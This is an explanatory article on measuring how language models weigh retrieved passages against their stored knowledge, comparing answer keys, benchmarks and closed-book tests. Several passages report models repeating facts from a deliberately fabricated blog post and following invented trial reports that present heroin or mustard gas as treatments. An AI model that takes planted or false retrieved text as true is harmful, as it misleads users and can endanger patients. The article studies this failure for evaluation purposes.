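# Measuring whether a language model follows correct context and resists misleading context

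## Why a model must both follow and resist what it reads

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training sets the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and in doing so stores many facts, such as capitals, birthplaces and who wrote which novel. Researchers call this store parametric memory. It ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest training text, and it has gaps on obscure subjects even before that date. The model's second source is the prompt, the text it receives along with the question. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) call the two sources prior knowledge and context knowledge, and they say it is an open question how a model balances them.

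Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fills the second source automatically. A program takes the user's question, searches the web or a collection of documents, and inserts the few pieces of text that seem most relevant into the prompt. The model then writes an answer using both the inserted text and its own parameters. When a fact changes, the model doesn't need to be retrained as long as the search finds a document with the new fact. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, every major chatbot platform now advertises some way to get past the limits of fixed training data. In January 2026, its researchers asked ChatGPT about the US attack on Caracas two days after it happened. The news was almost certainly too recent to be in the model's parameters, but the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly.

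A passage, or context, is text in the prompt from which the model may take its answer. A passage is right if it gives a true answer and wrong if it gives a false one, however reputable its source. The closed-book answer is the model's reply to the same question without a passage. It serves as a measure of the model's memory, but an imperfect one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found models that had stored both an outdated fact and its replacement, and that gave the outdated one by default.

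### Two ways to fail

In May 2024 Google was rolling out AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above its search results. One of them told a user whose cheese was sliding off a pizza to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Fortune (2024) traced the advice to what looked like a joke posted on the forum site Reddit 11 years earlier. *AI Overviews*, Google's account of the episode, confirms that some summaries had drawn on sarcastic or trolling forum posts. It also says that Google designs the feature to show only information that top web results back up. The glue answer met that standard because a web page did back it up, even though the advice was bad.

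The model very likely had better information about glue in its parameters and followed the page instead, though Google's account includes no closed-book answer to confirm this. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, write without qualification that it "knew better". The repairs Google listed mostly concern which queries get a summary and which pages feed it, including limits on satire and user-generated content. They reduce the number of wrong passages the model reads but do not make it any better at recognising one that gets through.

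Models still repeat false claims from what they read. *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes how a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews soon repeated as true. Unlike the glue claim, these facts were new, so the models probably had no memory to set against them, a difference that matters for measurement. The US radio network NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard compiled 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well. AI summaries in search results warranted more caution, depending on the product.

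The opposite failure is to keep an old answer when the passage rightly corrects it. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, give the example of the baseball player Juan Soto. The model's training data end in 2024, and from memory it places Soto at the San Diego Padres, a former team. The passage reports that he joined the New York Mets in 2025. Answering "Padres" would be a failure to follow the passage, but the model in this example correctly answers "Mets". Wallat and colleagues also tested eight open models on facts that had changed in 2025. When given a correct passage for questions they had got wrong without one, the models repeated their old answer on between 1.3% (Gemma-3-4B) and 14.1% (GPT-OSS-120B) of those questions.

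Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, a document listing Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many the country had won, it answered "Two". The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that Google's Gemini 3 kept telling the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the year was still 2024. When he showed it news articles and images from 2025, it wrongly dismissed them as fabricated. The same response would have been right if the articles had been forged.

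### The four cells

The passage and the model's closed-book answer can each be right or wrong, so every question falls into one of four cells. The table shows the share of true answers that Wallat and colleagues measured in each cell for two of the models they tested. The questions are about stable facts such as birthplaces and parents. The smaller model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama that its developers trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the larger is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

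| Passage | Closed-book answer | What a true answer takes | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | following the passage | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| wrong | right | resisting the passage | 9.7% | 56.6% |
| right | right | either source will do | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| wrong | wrong | an answer found in neither source | 2.5% | 2.9% |

Only the first two rows test a choice between sources. In both, the passage and the closed-book answer disagree and one of them is true, so the model's reply shows which source it followed. The first row tests context faithfulness, which means giving the answer the passage supports even when it contradicts the model's memory. Some tests require this only when the passage is right, while others always require it, and the difference turns out to be large. The second row tests robustness to misleading context, which means giving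 the true answer although the passage contains a false one. The medical benchmark *HealthContradict* (2025) also defines the two matching failures relative to the closed-book answer, and calls them over-reliance on parametric knowledge and vulnerability to misleading context.

When the passage and the model's own knowledge are both right, the model can answer correctly by copying the passage, ignoring it, or weighing it carefully. Nearly every model does well on these questions. They are still useful for checking that the model can read the passages and that the grader marks correct answers as correct.

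When the passage and the model's closed-book answer are both wrong, the model gains nothing by choosing well between them. The two wrong answers may be the same or different. For example, a passage might falsely place Soto on the Chicago White Sox when the model's closed-book answer is the Padres. This is a conflict question, meaning one on which the passage and the closed-book answer disagree, although both answers are wrong. An evaluator who counts all conflict questions together will mix such cases with those that test whether the model chooses the correct source.

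The table also shows why a single number misleads. The small model is slightly ahead on the first row but 47 points behind on the second, because it nearly always gives up a correct answer from memory when a wrong passage contradicts it. It does this even though the prompt told it to evaluate the passage critically and not to rely on it by default.

### Why the two demands conflict

Right and wrong passages often look alike, which makes it hard for a model to score well on both rows. Wallat and colleagues produced their wrong passages by asking a language model for short paragraphs in a neutral, encyclopedic tone, with convincing detail and no hedging. One describes a "blockbuster trade in early 2025", which never happened, that made Soto a cornerstone of the Padres lineup. The true report that he joined the Mets in 2025 is no more plausible on its face, since both name a real team and a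 date after the model's cutoff, and players do change teams. The two kinds of passage also had similar average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The averages were 20.7 for the true passages and 22.9 for the false ones, with a wide spread in both groups.

The disagreement also doesn't show which source is wrong, only that at least one is. Pham Van and Tran prove this formally for one common way of measuring disagreement. A reader with no other information has to treat the Mets passage and the White Sox passage alike. Wallat and colleagues concede that, in their scheme, a model cannot reject the false White Sox passage on the grounds that team membership is stable, and "has to use other cues".

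Sometimes other cues help a model judge whether a passage is correct. Birthplaces do not change, so a passage that changes Soto's from Santo Domingo to Havana cannot be an update, and a model with a firm memory has good reason to reject it. The source may also be known to be unreliable, or the claim may be absurd, as with the glue. A model needs such cues to do better than blindly trusting or distrusting what it reads. Without them, a developer who makes a model more willing to accept passages will see more true answers in the first row of the table and fewer in the second.

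To quantify the trade-off, suppose an evaluator collects 100 conflict questions. On 50 of them, the passage is right and the closed-book answer is wrong, and on the other 50 the reverse is true. The share of right passages, *f*, is therefore one half. We can then compare some policies that need no judgement, assuming that each can copy either source without error.

| Policy | True answers, passage right (of 50) | True answers, passage wrong (of 50) | Total (of 100) |
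|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the passage | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always ignore the passage | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Follow it 80% of the time, at random | 40 on average | 10 on average | 50 on average |

The first column of results gives right-passage accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when the passage is right. The second gives wrong-passage accuracy, the share answered correctly when the passage is wrong. Both columns count only conflict questions. Including questions where the sources agree would change the figures, so anyone reporting either accuracy has to specify which questions it counts. A model's pair of accuracies at one setting is its operating point. The operating point is 100% and 0% for always-follow, and 0% and 100% for always-ignore.

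A single-axis metric scores a model using only correct passages, only wrong passages, or only agreement with the passage. A model that always follows the passage gets full marks on the first and third kinds, and one that always ignores it gets full marks on the second. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) say they included both correct and wrong passages in *ClashEval* because a model could otherwise excel at rejecting wrong context "by simply always ignoring the context". The opposite flaw, rewarding a model that always follows the passage, is easier to overlook because following a document closely looks like diligence.

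A model may also abstain, meaning that it declines to commit to an answer. A model that always abstained would score zero in both columns if only true answers were counted. It would also give no false answers, and whether it gets credit for that depends on the scoring rule.

The random policy is a useful baseline for real models. If a model follows the passage with the same probability *p* whether the passage is right or wrong, and otherwise gives its closed-book answer, its accuracy on these questions is *p* with right passages and 1 − *p* with wrong ones. The two accuracies always add up to 100%, so trusting passages more raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. For the sum to exceed 100%, the model has to follow right passages more often than wrong ones.

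By this measure, the small model in the first table does little more than follow the context, since its scores of 91.6 and 9.7 add up to 101.3. GPT-OSS-120B reaches 144.9, so it is more selective about when to keep its stored answers. Explicit reasoning about whether a fact can change probably doesn't explain this, because Wallat and colleagues found it in well under 1% of the model's reasoning traces on stable facts. More likely, the model keeps the answers it has stored firmly and drops its guesses. The two scores necessarily come from different questions, those it had right and those it had wrong, so how firmly the answers are stored could alone explain why it keeps some and drops others.

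On facts that changed in 2025, the advantage disappears. GPT-OSS-120B gives the true answer on 60.9% of questions where it should follow the context and 30.5% where it should resist it, a sum of 91.4. The small model scores 83.0% and 7.8%, a sum of 90.8. (Sums can fall below 100 because models also give answers found in neither source.) The resisting figure for GPT-OSS-120B calls for some caution because it rests on only about 270 questions, the few whose new answer the model already had, and the researchers suspect that some of those answers were lucky guesses. Still, we would expect this drop if the model cannot tell a false report of a change from a true one. The drop also occurs on the kind of question that people add retrieval to answer.

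## Deciding which answer counts as correct

Wallat and colleagues marked a reply as correct if it was true, whatever the passage stated. Many other tests mark a reply as correct if it matches the passage, even when the passage is false. The two rules give the same result when the passage is right, but when it is wrong, a reply that is correct under one rule is incorrect under the other.

### The same replies under two keys

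*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConFiQA, a benchmark that scores replies against the passage. The researchers took true facts about well-known people, places and works from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4 write a description of about 100 words around each one. They then replaced the true answer in the text with a false one of the same type. One passage mentions Kyiv's cathedral and nightlife but places the city in South America. When the question asks which continent Kyiv is in, the paper calls "South America" the faithful response and "Europe" the stubborn one.

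They report three main quantities:

- *P_c* is the percentage of replies that give the passage's false answer. A reply does not count if it negates that answer or also contains the true one.
- *P_o* is the percentage of replies that contain the true answer.
- *M_R* is the stubborn share of the replies that gave one answer or the other: *M_R = P_o / (P_c + P_o)*. (The paper's formula has *P_s*, an older and looser count of false answers, in place of *P_c*, but the published ConFiQA figures fit *P_c*.)

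Bi and colleagues want *P_c* to be high and the other two low. The table gives their results on single-hop questions, which take only one fact to answer, and each model's rank under either key.

| Model | *P_c* | *P_o* | *M_R* | Rank if the passage is the key | Rank if the world is the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 25.6 | 29.4 | 1 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.3 | 29.0 | 34.4 | 2 | 7 |
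| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 40.5 | 50.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 44.3 | 55.3 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 53.9 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4 | 48.3 | 63.7 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 43.3 | 65.4 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 56.7 | 82.5 | 8 | 1 |

GPT-4o ranks worst of the eight models when the passage's answer counts as correct and best when the true answer does. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, ranks best on the first key and worst on the second. Under the second key, *P_o* is the accuracy with a wrong passage over all questions, since ConFiQA has no closed-book test to identify the conflict questions. Bi and colleagues conclude that context faithfulness tends to decline as models become larger and more advanced, although they want further experiments to confirm it. Someone who scored the same replies for truth could conclude that more advanced models tend to be better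 at rejecting falsehoods.

*M_R* also leaves out replies that count towards neither *P_c* nor *P_o*, whichever answer key is used. These make up about 31% of GPT-4o's replies. A model that gave the passage's answer to one question in a hundred and refused the other 99 would get a perfect *M_R* of zero.

Rewarding a false answer makes sense because it shows whether the reply came from the passage. If the passage placed Kyiv in Europe, a model could answer correctly without reading it. False passages can also replace news that the model has never seen, which is hard to collect for thousands of questions. But this only works if models treat invented changes as they would treat real ones. Kyiv cannot have moved to South America, and a model that rejects that claim might still accept that Juan Soto joined the Mets. A low *P_c* could mean that the model relies on its memory regardless of the passage,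 or that it rejects claims that could not be true. Bi and colleagues' scores come only from false passages, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the passages also support the false answer inconsistently. One credits the music for *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer in its first sentence, then twice praises the work of "Williams", the real composer. Llama-2-7B answered "John Williams", which Bi and colleagues list as a stubborn response.

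The choice of answer key matters more when a model is trained on it. The paper's method, Context-DPO, uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable. The preferred reply gives the passage's false answer, and the rejected reply gives the true one. Training raised Llama-2-7B's *P_c* on single-hop questions from 61.5 to 92.3 and cut its *P_o* from 25.6 to 3.3. Before training, Llama-3-8B replied that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote *The Silmarillion*, "not Hikaru Nakamura". After training, it named Nakamura, a chess grandmaster, as the author.

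Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores changed by little more than two points at most, and the researchers recommend this kind of training as standard practice. But the TruthfulQA questions came without passages, so the results show only that the trained models still have their memorized knowledge. The fall in *P_o* suggests that the models will seldom use that knowledge to reject a false passage.

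### One reply, graded both ways

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reuses ConFiQA's counterfactual passages but counts the true answer as correct, whereas ConFiQA counts the passage's answer. It treats the passages as wrong context because its method, Knowledgeable-R1, trains models to fall back on memory when a passage misleads them.

A ConFiQA question about the English footballer Bobby Moore shows how the reversal affects a single reply. It asks for the head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. In the passage, Moore is an American citizen and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, who is actually a Bosnian politician.

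| Reply | Passage as the key | World as the key |
|---|---|---|
| Charles III | wrong ("stubborn") | correct |
| Željko Komšić | correct ("faithful") | wrong |
| Joe Biden | wrong | wrong |

A model might give the third reply if it accepted that Moore was American but relied on memory for the president in 2024. It would have followed half of the passage, but no scorer would give it credit. Such replies may be common on this kind of question, which depends on several linked facts, all of them false in the passage. On ConFiQA's questions of this type, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 1.6% of the time and the true answer 30.3% of the time. The other 68% of its replies matched neither answer, and the published figures do not show how many mixed the two sources and how many objected to the passage.

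The Moore question also shows that an answer key based on real-world facts needs a date. "Charles III" has been the true answer only since September 2022. An evaluator who takes the answers from an old copy of a database will mark some up-to-date replies as errors.

### A fall in score that mixes the keys

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) also rewards false answers, but its prompt tells the model to give the exact answer "using only the information provided in the context". The counterfactual part of the benchmark has about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level. For each, a language model wrote several paragraphs of made-up evidence for a false option. For example, a question about why a tree branch floats on water comes with an article about iron-like compounds in wood and early shipbuilders who used magnetised timber. The answer key lists "wood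 is magnetic" as correct, so a model that chooses "wood is buoyant" is marked wrong.

GPT-4o scored 96.3% on these questions without a passage, when the true answer counted as correct, and 47.5% with a passage, when the false answer in the passage counted instead. Ming and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline and a significant gap in faithfulness, since people found the passage's answer 95% of the time on a subset of the questions. The low second score shows that GPT-4o often failed to do as the prompt asked, but the size of the drop is less informative because the correct answers changed. A model that knew every true answer and ignored every passage would drop from 100% to 0% while giving the same replies.

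A reader also cannot work out GPT-4o's accuracy on wrong passages from the published score. That accuracy would be 52.5% if every reply that did not match the passage matched the facts, but each question has three to five options, so some of those replies may match neither.

When a model is instructed to answer from a passage, it is reasonable to mark its answers against that passage, even if the passage is false. Reading tests about fantasy novels are marked the same way. It's harder to say what a model should do when someone asks a sincere question and a search engine returns false text.

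### When following the evidence is dangerous

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) add false passages to medical questions, where a reply that follows the passage can endanger a patient.

They began with 203 questions that compare the effect of a treatment with that of a control, such as a placebo. Each came with the reports of the clinical trials behind an expert review, about two per question on average. The experts' answer was "Higher", "Lower" or "No Difference". Mo and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini replace the treatment, in both the question and the reports, with one of the following:

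- a made-up word, such as "blirbex";
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition;
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball;
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas or heroin.

The rest of the text, including the trial results, stayed the same. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the toxic versions, which left 809 altered questions. The researchers gave these questions to nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and several open models. They also added "Uncertain" as a possible answer.

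Their main measure is evidence adherence, the share of replies that match the experts' answer for the original treatment. They point out that a higher rate is not necessarily better. With "blirbex", most users would want the model to adhere, because any new drug has a name the model has never seen. With heroin, adhering means accepting a poison as a therapy because the text describes a successful trial. A model with good judgement would therefore follow the evidence on blirbex but hesitate to follow it on heroin.

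The models largely failed to make this distinction. Without the trial reports, they were more likely to answer "Uncertain", so they had at least some relevant knowledge. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. One version of the prompt included an instruction to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean towards "Uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible. Even then, replacing the real treatment raised the rate of "Uncertain" by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. None of the models refused to answer.

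Mo and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether the models' written reasoning showed any awareness of the problem. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 90% of a sample of 70. When the prompt included evidence about a toxic substance, up to 80% of outputs showed no awareness. Other outputs mentioned something odd but explained it away. One reply suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another began calculating the results for the "ladder" arm of an HIV trial.

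It is less clear what the models should have answered. Mo and colleagues decline to set a rule for all such cases and say that the boundary between faithfulness and safety is unclear. "Uncertain" is also an awkward choice for the correct answer, because the multiple-choice prompt defines it in terms of weak, imprecise or missing evidence, and the altered trials are as precise as the originals. A careful doctor would probably report what the document states and warn that it cannot be genuine. None of the four labels fits that reply, which is a good reason to rate awareness separately, as the researchers did.

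The study also gives evaluators a reason to distinguish among wrong passages. A grader that rewards agreement with the passage can give a model the same point for accepting that a branch is magnetic as for endorsing a toxic dose of cocaine.

### How an instruction settles the matter

Often the simplest way to choose a key is to check what the user asked for. Bi and colleagues tested how the wording of the question affects the score. Adding "based on the given text" raised Qwen2-7B's *P_c* on single-hop questions from 24.0 to 38.3. Attributing the passage to a man called Bob and asking for the answer "in Bob's opinion" raised it to 58.0. The second wording makes the two keys agree, because if Bob has said that Nakamura wrote *The Silmarillion*, then "Nakamura" is the true answer to a question about Bob's opinion. The model had probably seemed stubborn at least partly because it was answering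 a question about the world. Llama-3-8B was an exception, as its *P_c* fell from 35.8 to 25.7 with the first wording and to 32.7 with the second.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, make the instruction part of the test. They use three:

- *Context-exclusive*: answer only from the supplied information, even if it is incorrect, and say "I don't know" if none of it is relevant.
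- *Context-first*: use the supplied information if it is relevant, even if it is incorrect, and otherwise rely on memory.
- *Memory-first*: rely on memory if certain of it, and otherwise use the supplied information.

The correct answer then depends on both the instruction and the passage. For the question about Kyiv, the rules give the following answer key, assuming the model is certain of the geography.

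| Instruction | Passage places Kyiv in Europe | Passage places Kyiv in South America | Passage is about something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-exclusive | Europe | South America | I don't know |
| Context-first | Europe | South America | Europe |
| Memory-first | Europe | Europe | Europe |

A test that uses only correct passages cannot show whether a model obeys any of these instructions. False passages distinguish the memory-first instruction from the other two, and irrelevant passages distinguish the context-exclusive instruction from the other two. The correct answers in the memory-first row also depend on the model, because a model that is unsure where Kyiv is should follow the passage, even if the passage places Kyiv in South America. Wu and colleagues handle this in their own synthetic dataset by keeping only questions whose underlying facts all the tested models knew.

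They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on three datasets. Their strictest score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under every combination of instruction and passage, and no model reached 50%. On conflict questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires several facts per answer, switching to the context-exclusive instruction raised Qwen's accuracy by nearly 20 points but lowered Llama's by up to 10.2. The instruction determines which answer is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will give that answer.

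Strict instructions can lower scores even when the passage is right. On HotpotQA, the smaller Qwen model scored up to 12.1 points lower with matching passages when it was told to answer only from them. Wu and colleagues examined samples of questions that models got wrong under this instruction but right under the others. For every model and dataset, more than half of the sampled errors were "I don't know", although the answer was in the text.

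The task can serve as an implicit instruction. A summary of a contract should report what the contract states, while a fact-check of an article should test its claims against other knowledge. In *Task Matters* (2026), Sun, Bai and Dredze found that relying more on context helps on tasks that the context alone should decide and hurts on tasks where the model's own knowledge should prevail. Raising a model's faithfulness score may therefore improve one product and make another worse.

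Right-passage accuracy and wrong-passage accuracy both count an answer as correct if it is true in the world, whatever the passage says. A prompt that tells the model to use only the passage is unsuitable for measuring them, because a model given a wrong passage would have to disobey the prompt to answer correctly. The test prompt for Knowledgeable-R1 avoids this problem by presenting the text under the heading "Retrieved information" and giving no rule for conflicts between the text and what the model knows, so the model has to judge which to trust.

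### Three abilities called robustness

Researchers often pair context faithfulness with a second score and call it robustness. The word can refer to at least three different abilities.

One sense of "robustness" is ignoring irrelevant passages. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat, Zaheer and colleagues, 2022) uses the word this way: a model should answer from memory when the passage has nothing to do with the question. When the passage is relevant and contradicts memory, the model should follow the passage, which the paper calls "controllability". A model could score perfectly on both and still follow every false passage that addressed the question.

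Some benchmarks count abstaining as correct when the passages are insufficient. PFaithBench (October 2026) tests this, as does one of FaithEval's tasks. In one FaithEval example, the passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and took transit in 2015, but the question asks which group was larger in 2009, so the model should reply "unknown". Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 75.8% with the original passages and 7.4% after Ming and colleagues removed the evidence.

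The third ability is resisting passages that are relevant, sufficient and false. This is robustness to misleading context, and wrong-passage accuracy measures it.

A good score on one of these is weak evidence of a good score on the others. A model that always ignored its passages would answer correctly on irrelevant and false ones whenever it remembered the answer, but it would fail the Dallas question by guessing. A model that abstained at the slightest doubt would do well on insufficient passages, but poorly on the other two kinds if only true answers counted as correct there.

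The same reply can also be correct under one test and wrong under another. Suppose a model remembers from its training data that more people in Dallas car-pooled in 2009. Under Li and colleagues' principle, it should use that knowledge when the passage doesn't help answer the question. Ming and colleagues use only the passage to decide whether a question is answerable, so they would mark the true answer wrong.

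Instructions to abstain may also lower accuracy on prompts that don't call for abstaining. In another FaithEval task, the documents contradict each other and the model should reply "conflict". When Ming and colleagues added that task's instruction to prompts with ordinary, consistent passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

### What to write down before testing

Since the answer key can move a model from last place to first, an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the replies can also choose the winner. It is safer to settle these points in advance:

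- **The key for each kind of passage.** State whether the passage or the world decides. If it is the world, name the source of the true answers and the date on which they were true.
- **The exact prompt.** Include any sentence that tells the model how far to trust the passage, and check that it is compatible with the key.
- **Which questions count.** Each accuracy can cover all questions or only conflict questions.
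- **Replies that mention both answers.** "The text places Kyiv in South America, but it is in Europe" is arguably the most helpful reply possible. Under ConFiQA's rules it counts towards *P_o*, and thus as stubborn.
- **Abstention.** "I don't know" may deserve credit when the passage is insufficient and none when it is right. Decide separately for false passages, where abstaining at least avoids repeating the error.
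- **The kind of robustness.** Report irrelevant, insufficient and false passages separately, and say which is which.
- **Errors that could cause harm.** If some wrong passages are dangerous to follow, as in the medical study, give them their own score so that a large number of harmless questions cannot hide them.
- **What to record.** For every reply, note whether it gave the passage's answer, the true answer, both or neither, and keep the text. Other people can then apply a different key. Bi and colleagues published both *P_c* and *P_o*, which is why a reader can rank their models either way.

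## Finding out what the model knows without the passage

With a fixed answer key, a passage is right or wrong regardless of the model, but whether it contradicts what the model learned in training depends on the model. For example, a passage reporting that Juan Soto joined the Mets in 2025 contradicts and corrects a model whose stored answer is the Padres. It creates no conflict for a model with newer training data, which already has this answer, or for a model that never stored his team, which has the passage as its only source.

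For that model, researchers would call the passage counter-memory. Without a closed-book test, an evaluator can badly overestimate how many such passages a benchmark contains. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) put 1,386 FaithEval questions to a small model without any documents. The model gave the true answer on 175 questions, the misleading answer on 34, and neither on 1,131, while the other 46 responses were ambiguous. Only the 175 questions it answered correctly, about one in eight, could therefore show whether this model gives up a true answer for a false one. Even that count is uncertain, since the paper calls its check "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge".

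Training also changes a model's closed-book answers. On one set of ConFiQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B's closed-book accuracy rose from 25.9% to 36.7% after Knowledgeable-R1 training. Training can also lower closed-book accuracy. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found signs that training a model only on facts it knows well makes weakly known facts harder to recall. Evaluators comparing a model before and after training therefore need to run the closed-book test on each version.

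### Asking the questions

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Put each question to the model with no passage, keeping the answer format and reasoning settings of the main test.
2. Ask again several times, by drawing random samples or by rewording the question.
3. Compare each reply with the true answer and with the answer the passage will give, allowing for aliases such as "UK" and "United Kingdom".
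4. Record the share of true replies, along with a confidence score if one is available.
5. Call the question known if the replies are always true, unknown if they never are, and unstable if they vary.

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses the same three-way split under different names. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is more lenient about samples but stricter about wording. It draws eight replies to each of four questions about a fact, and counts the fact as known if more than half of the gradable replies to each question are true. Two of the four questions reverse the fact, for example "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" instead of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, so the closed-book question should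 run in the same direction as the main test question.

The answer format can also hide what a model knows. Pham Van and Tran used prompts that asked for a name, and their models replied "Switzerland" to "Does absinthe come from Switzerland?" A grader expecting yes or no would mark that reply wrong even if the model knew where absinthe comes from.

Reasoning settings affect recall even of simple facts. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts in their benchmark with reasoning off, but only 11–12% with it on. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, and accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. If an evaluator turns reasoning off when testing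 memory but on when providing passages, gains from reasoning will look like an effect of the passages.

### One reply, many replies or a probability

The cheapest closed-book test is a single greedy reply, in which the model chooses the most probable token (a word or part of a word) at each step. The result is repeatable for a given prompt, but it can change with the prompt. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) introduced a sorting scheme called SliCK, which varies the worked examples placed before the question and also draws random samples. When *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* applied the scheme to its own facts, they fell into four groups:

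- On 46.6%, the greedy reply was true with every set of examples.
- On 32.4%, it was true with some sets and false with others.
- On 5.3%, the true answer appeared only in random samples.
- On 15.8%, it never appeared.

So for about a third of the facts, a single greedy reply would have depended partly on what the model knew and partly on which examples came first. The 2024 paper also found that using fewer than ten sets of examples misclassified some known facts as unknown.

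Repeated sampling reduces this problem but costs more. Calderon and colleagues estimate that a full profile of one frontier model, with ten questions on each of 2,150 facts, costs about $500.

Token probabilities give a confidence score from a single reply. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues average the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, which is possible only when the provider releases them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, compared this kind of score with agreement among repeated samples. They had Llama-3-8B keep its closed-book answer when its confidence exceeded 0.5 and otherwise take the passage's answer. Averaged over right and wrong passages, accuracy was 58.7% with probabilities and 55.7% with repeated samples. After they tuned the threshold on separate questions, accuracy was 60.6% and 60.7%, so the choice of threshold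 mattered more than the choice of measure, at least for this model.

A confidence score can also match a model's accuracy on average but fail to distinguish true answers from false ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer. Because every answer has the same score, no threshold can separate them.

### Memory strength

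Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measure how consistently a model answers when the wording changes. They generate seven paraphrases of each question, collect the closed-book answers, and use a language model to group the answers that agree. If group *i* contains *N_i* of the *n* = 7 answers, the memory strength of the question is

*S = Σ (N_i / n) · log(N_i / n)*

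This score is the negative entropy of the answers, so it is zero when all seven agree and falls as they vary more. The study divides the scores into four bands, whose limits are consistent with using natural logarithms in the entropy formula.

| How the seven answers split | *S* | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | high |
| 6 + 1 | −0.41 | mid-high |
| 5 + 2 | −0.60 | mid-low |
| 3 + 2 + 2 | −1.08 | low |
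| all different | −1.95 | low |

A question moves down from the high band if even one of the model's replies gives a different answer. For example, when asked who sings "Mary Did You Know?", LLaMA2-7B named Mark Lowry in three of the four printed replies and Brandy Clark in the other.

Li and colleagues then wrote a short passage for each question that contradicted the model's answer, and discarded any passage whose answer matched one of the seven replies. Six models chose between the memory answer, the passage's answer and "Uncertain". The questions came from popQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and Natural Questions, whose subjects are generally better known. The share of memory answers rose with memory strength in all six models and on both datasets.

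| One-sentence passage | Memory answer, popQA | Memory answer, Natural Questions | "Uncertain", Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.44% | 7.20% | 0% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 7.69% | 26.41% | 13.71% |
| GPT-4 | 13.29% | 50.04% | 1.96% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.65% | 1.96% | 41.64% |

Memory strength explains differences between questions better than differences between models. LLaMA3.2-3B had the weakest memory of the six models but the second-highest share of memory answers, while Claude 3.5 had a strong memory but mostly did not answer from it when it conflicted with the passage. The form of the passage also mattered. Repeating the sentence once cut GPT-4's share of memory answers on Natural Questions from 50.04% to 20.24%, and following the original sentence with two paraphrases cut it to 11.27%.

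The study doesn't require the memory answer to be true. A model that repeats the same misconception seven times gets the maximum score, and keeping that answer counts the same as keeping a true one, so these shares can't be used as wrong-passage accuracy. Evaluators who use this measure should also check whether the answers are true and separate consistent errors from scattered guesses. Both are "unknown" in the three-way split, but consistent errors are probably harder to correct with a right passage.

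It is also unclear how much of the disagreement among the seven answers comes from the wording. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between questions that stayed close to the source text and natural rephrasings. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, which would also appear if the model were asked the same wording repeatedly.

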